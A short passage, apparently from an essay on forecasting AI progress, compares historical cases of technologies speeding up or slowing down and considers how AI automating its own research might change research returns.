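AI is probably subject to several of the mechanisms that sped up or slowed down earlier technologies, all at once. Replacement of older methods sped up computing in the 1940s and DNA sequencing after 2007, and growing effort helped solar power after 2004. These cases support the view that AI will keep accelerating. The evidence for a slowdown includes the histories of processor clock speeds and supersonic flight, and the growing number of people that research requires.

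Historical parallels are harder to find for the use of AI to speed up AI research. Chips are the nearest case, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Even so, keeping up Moore's law took many more researchers over time. Better design tools seem to have offset only part of the growing difficulty.

But people using those tools still had to choose the problems and interpret the results. No technology with a long record has taken over most of the research on its own successor, so the historical record has no measured value of σ for a machine that does. The first good estimate would come from an AI company whose models kept improving at the same rate after its research staff and computing budget stopped growing.
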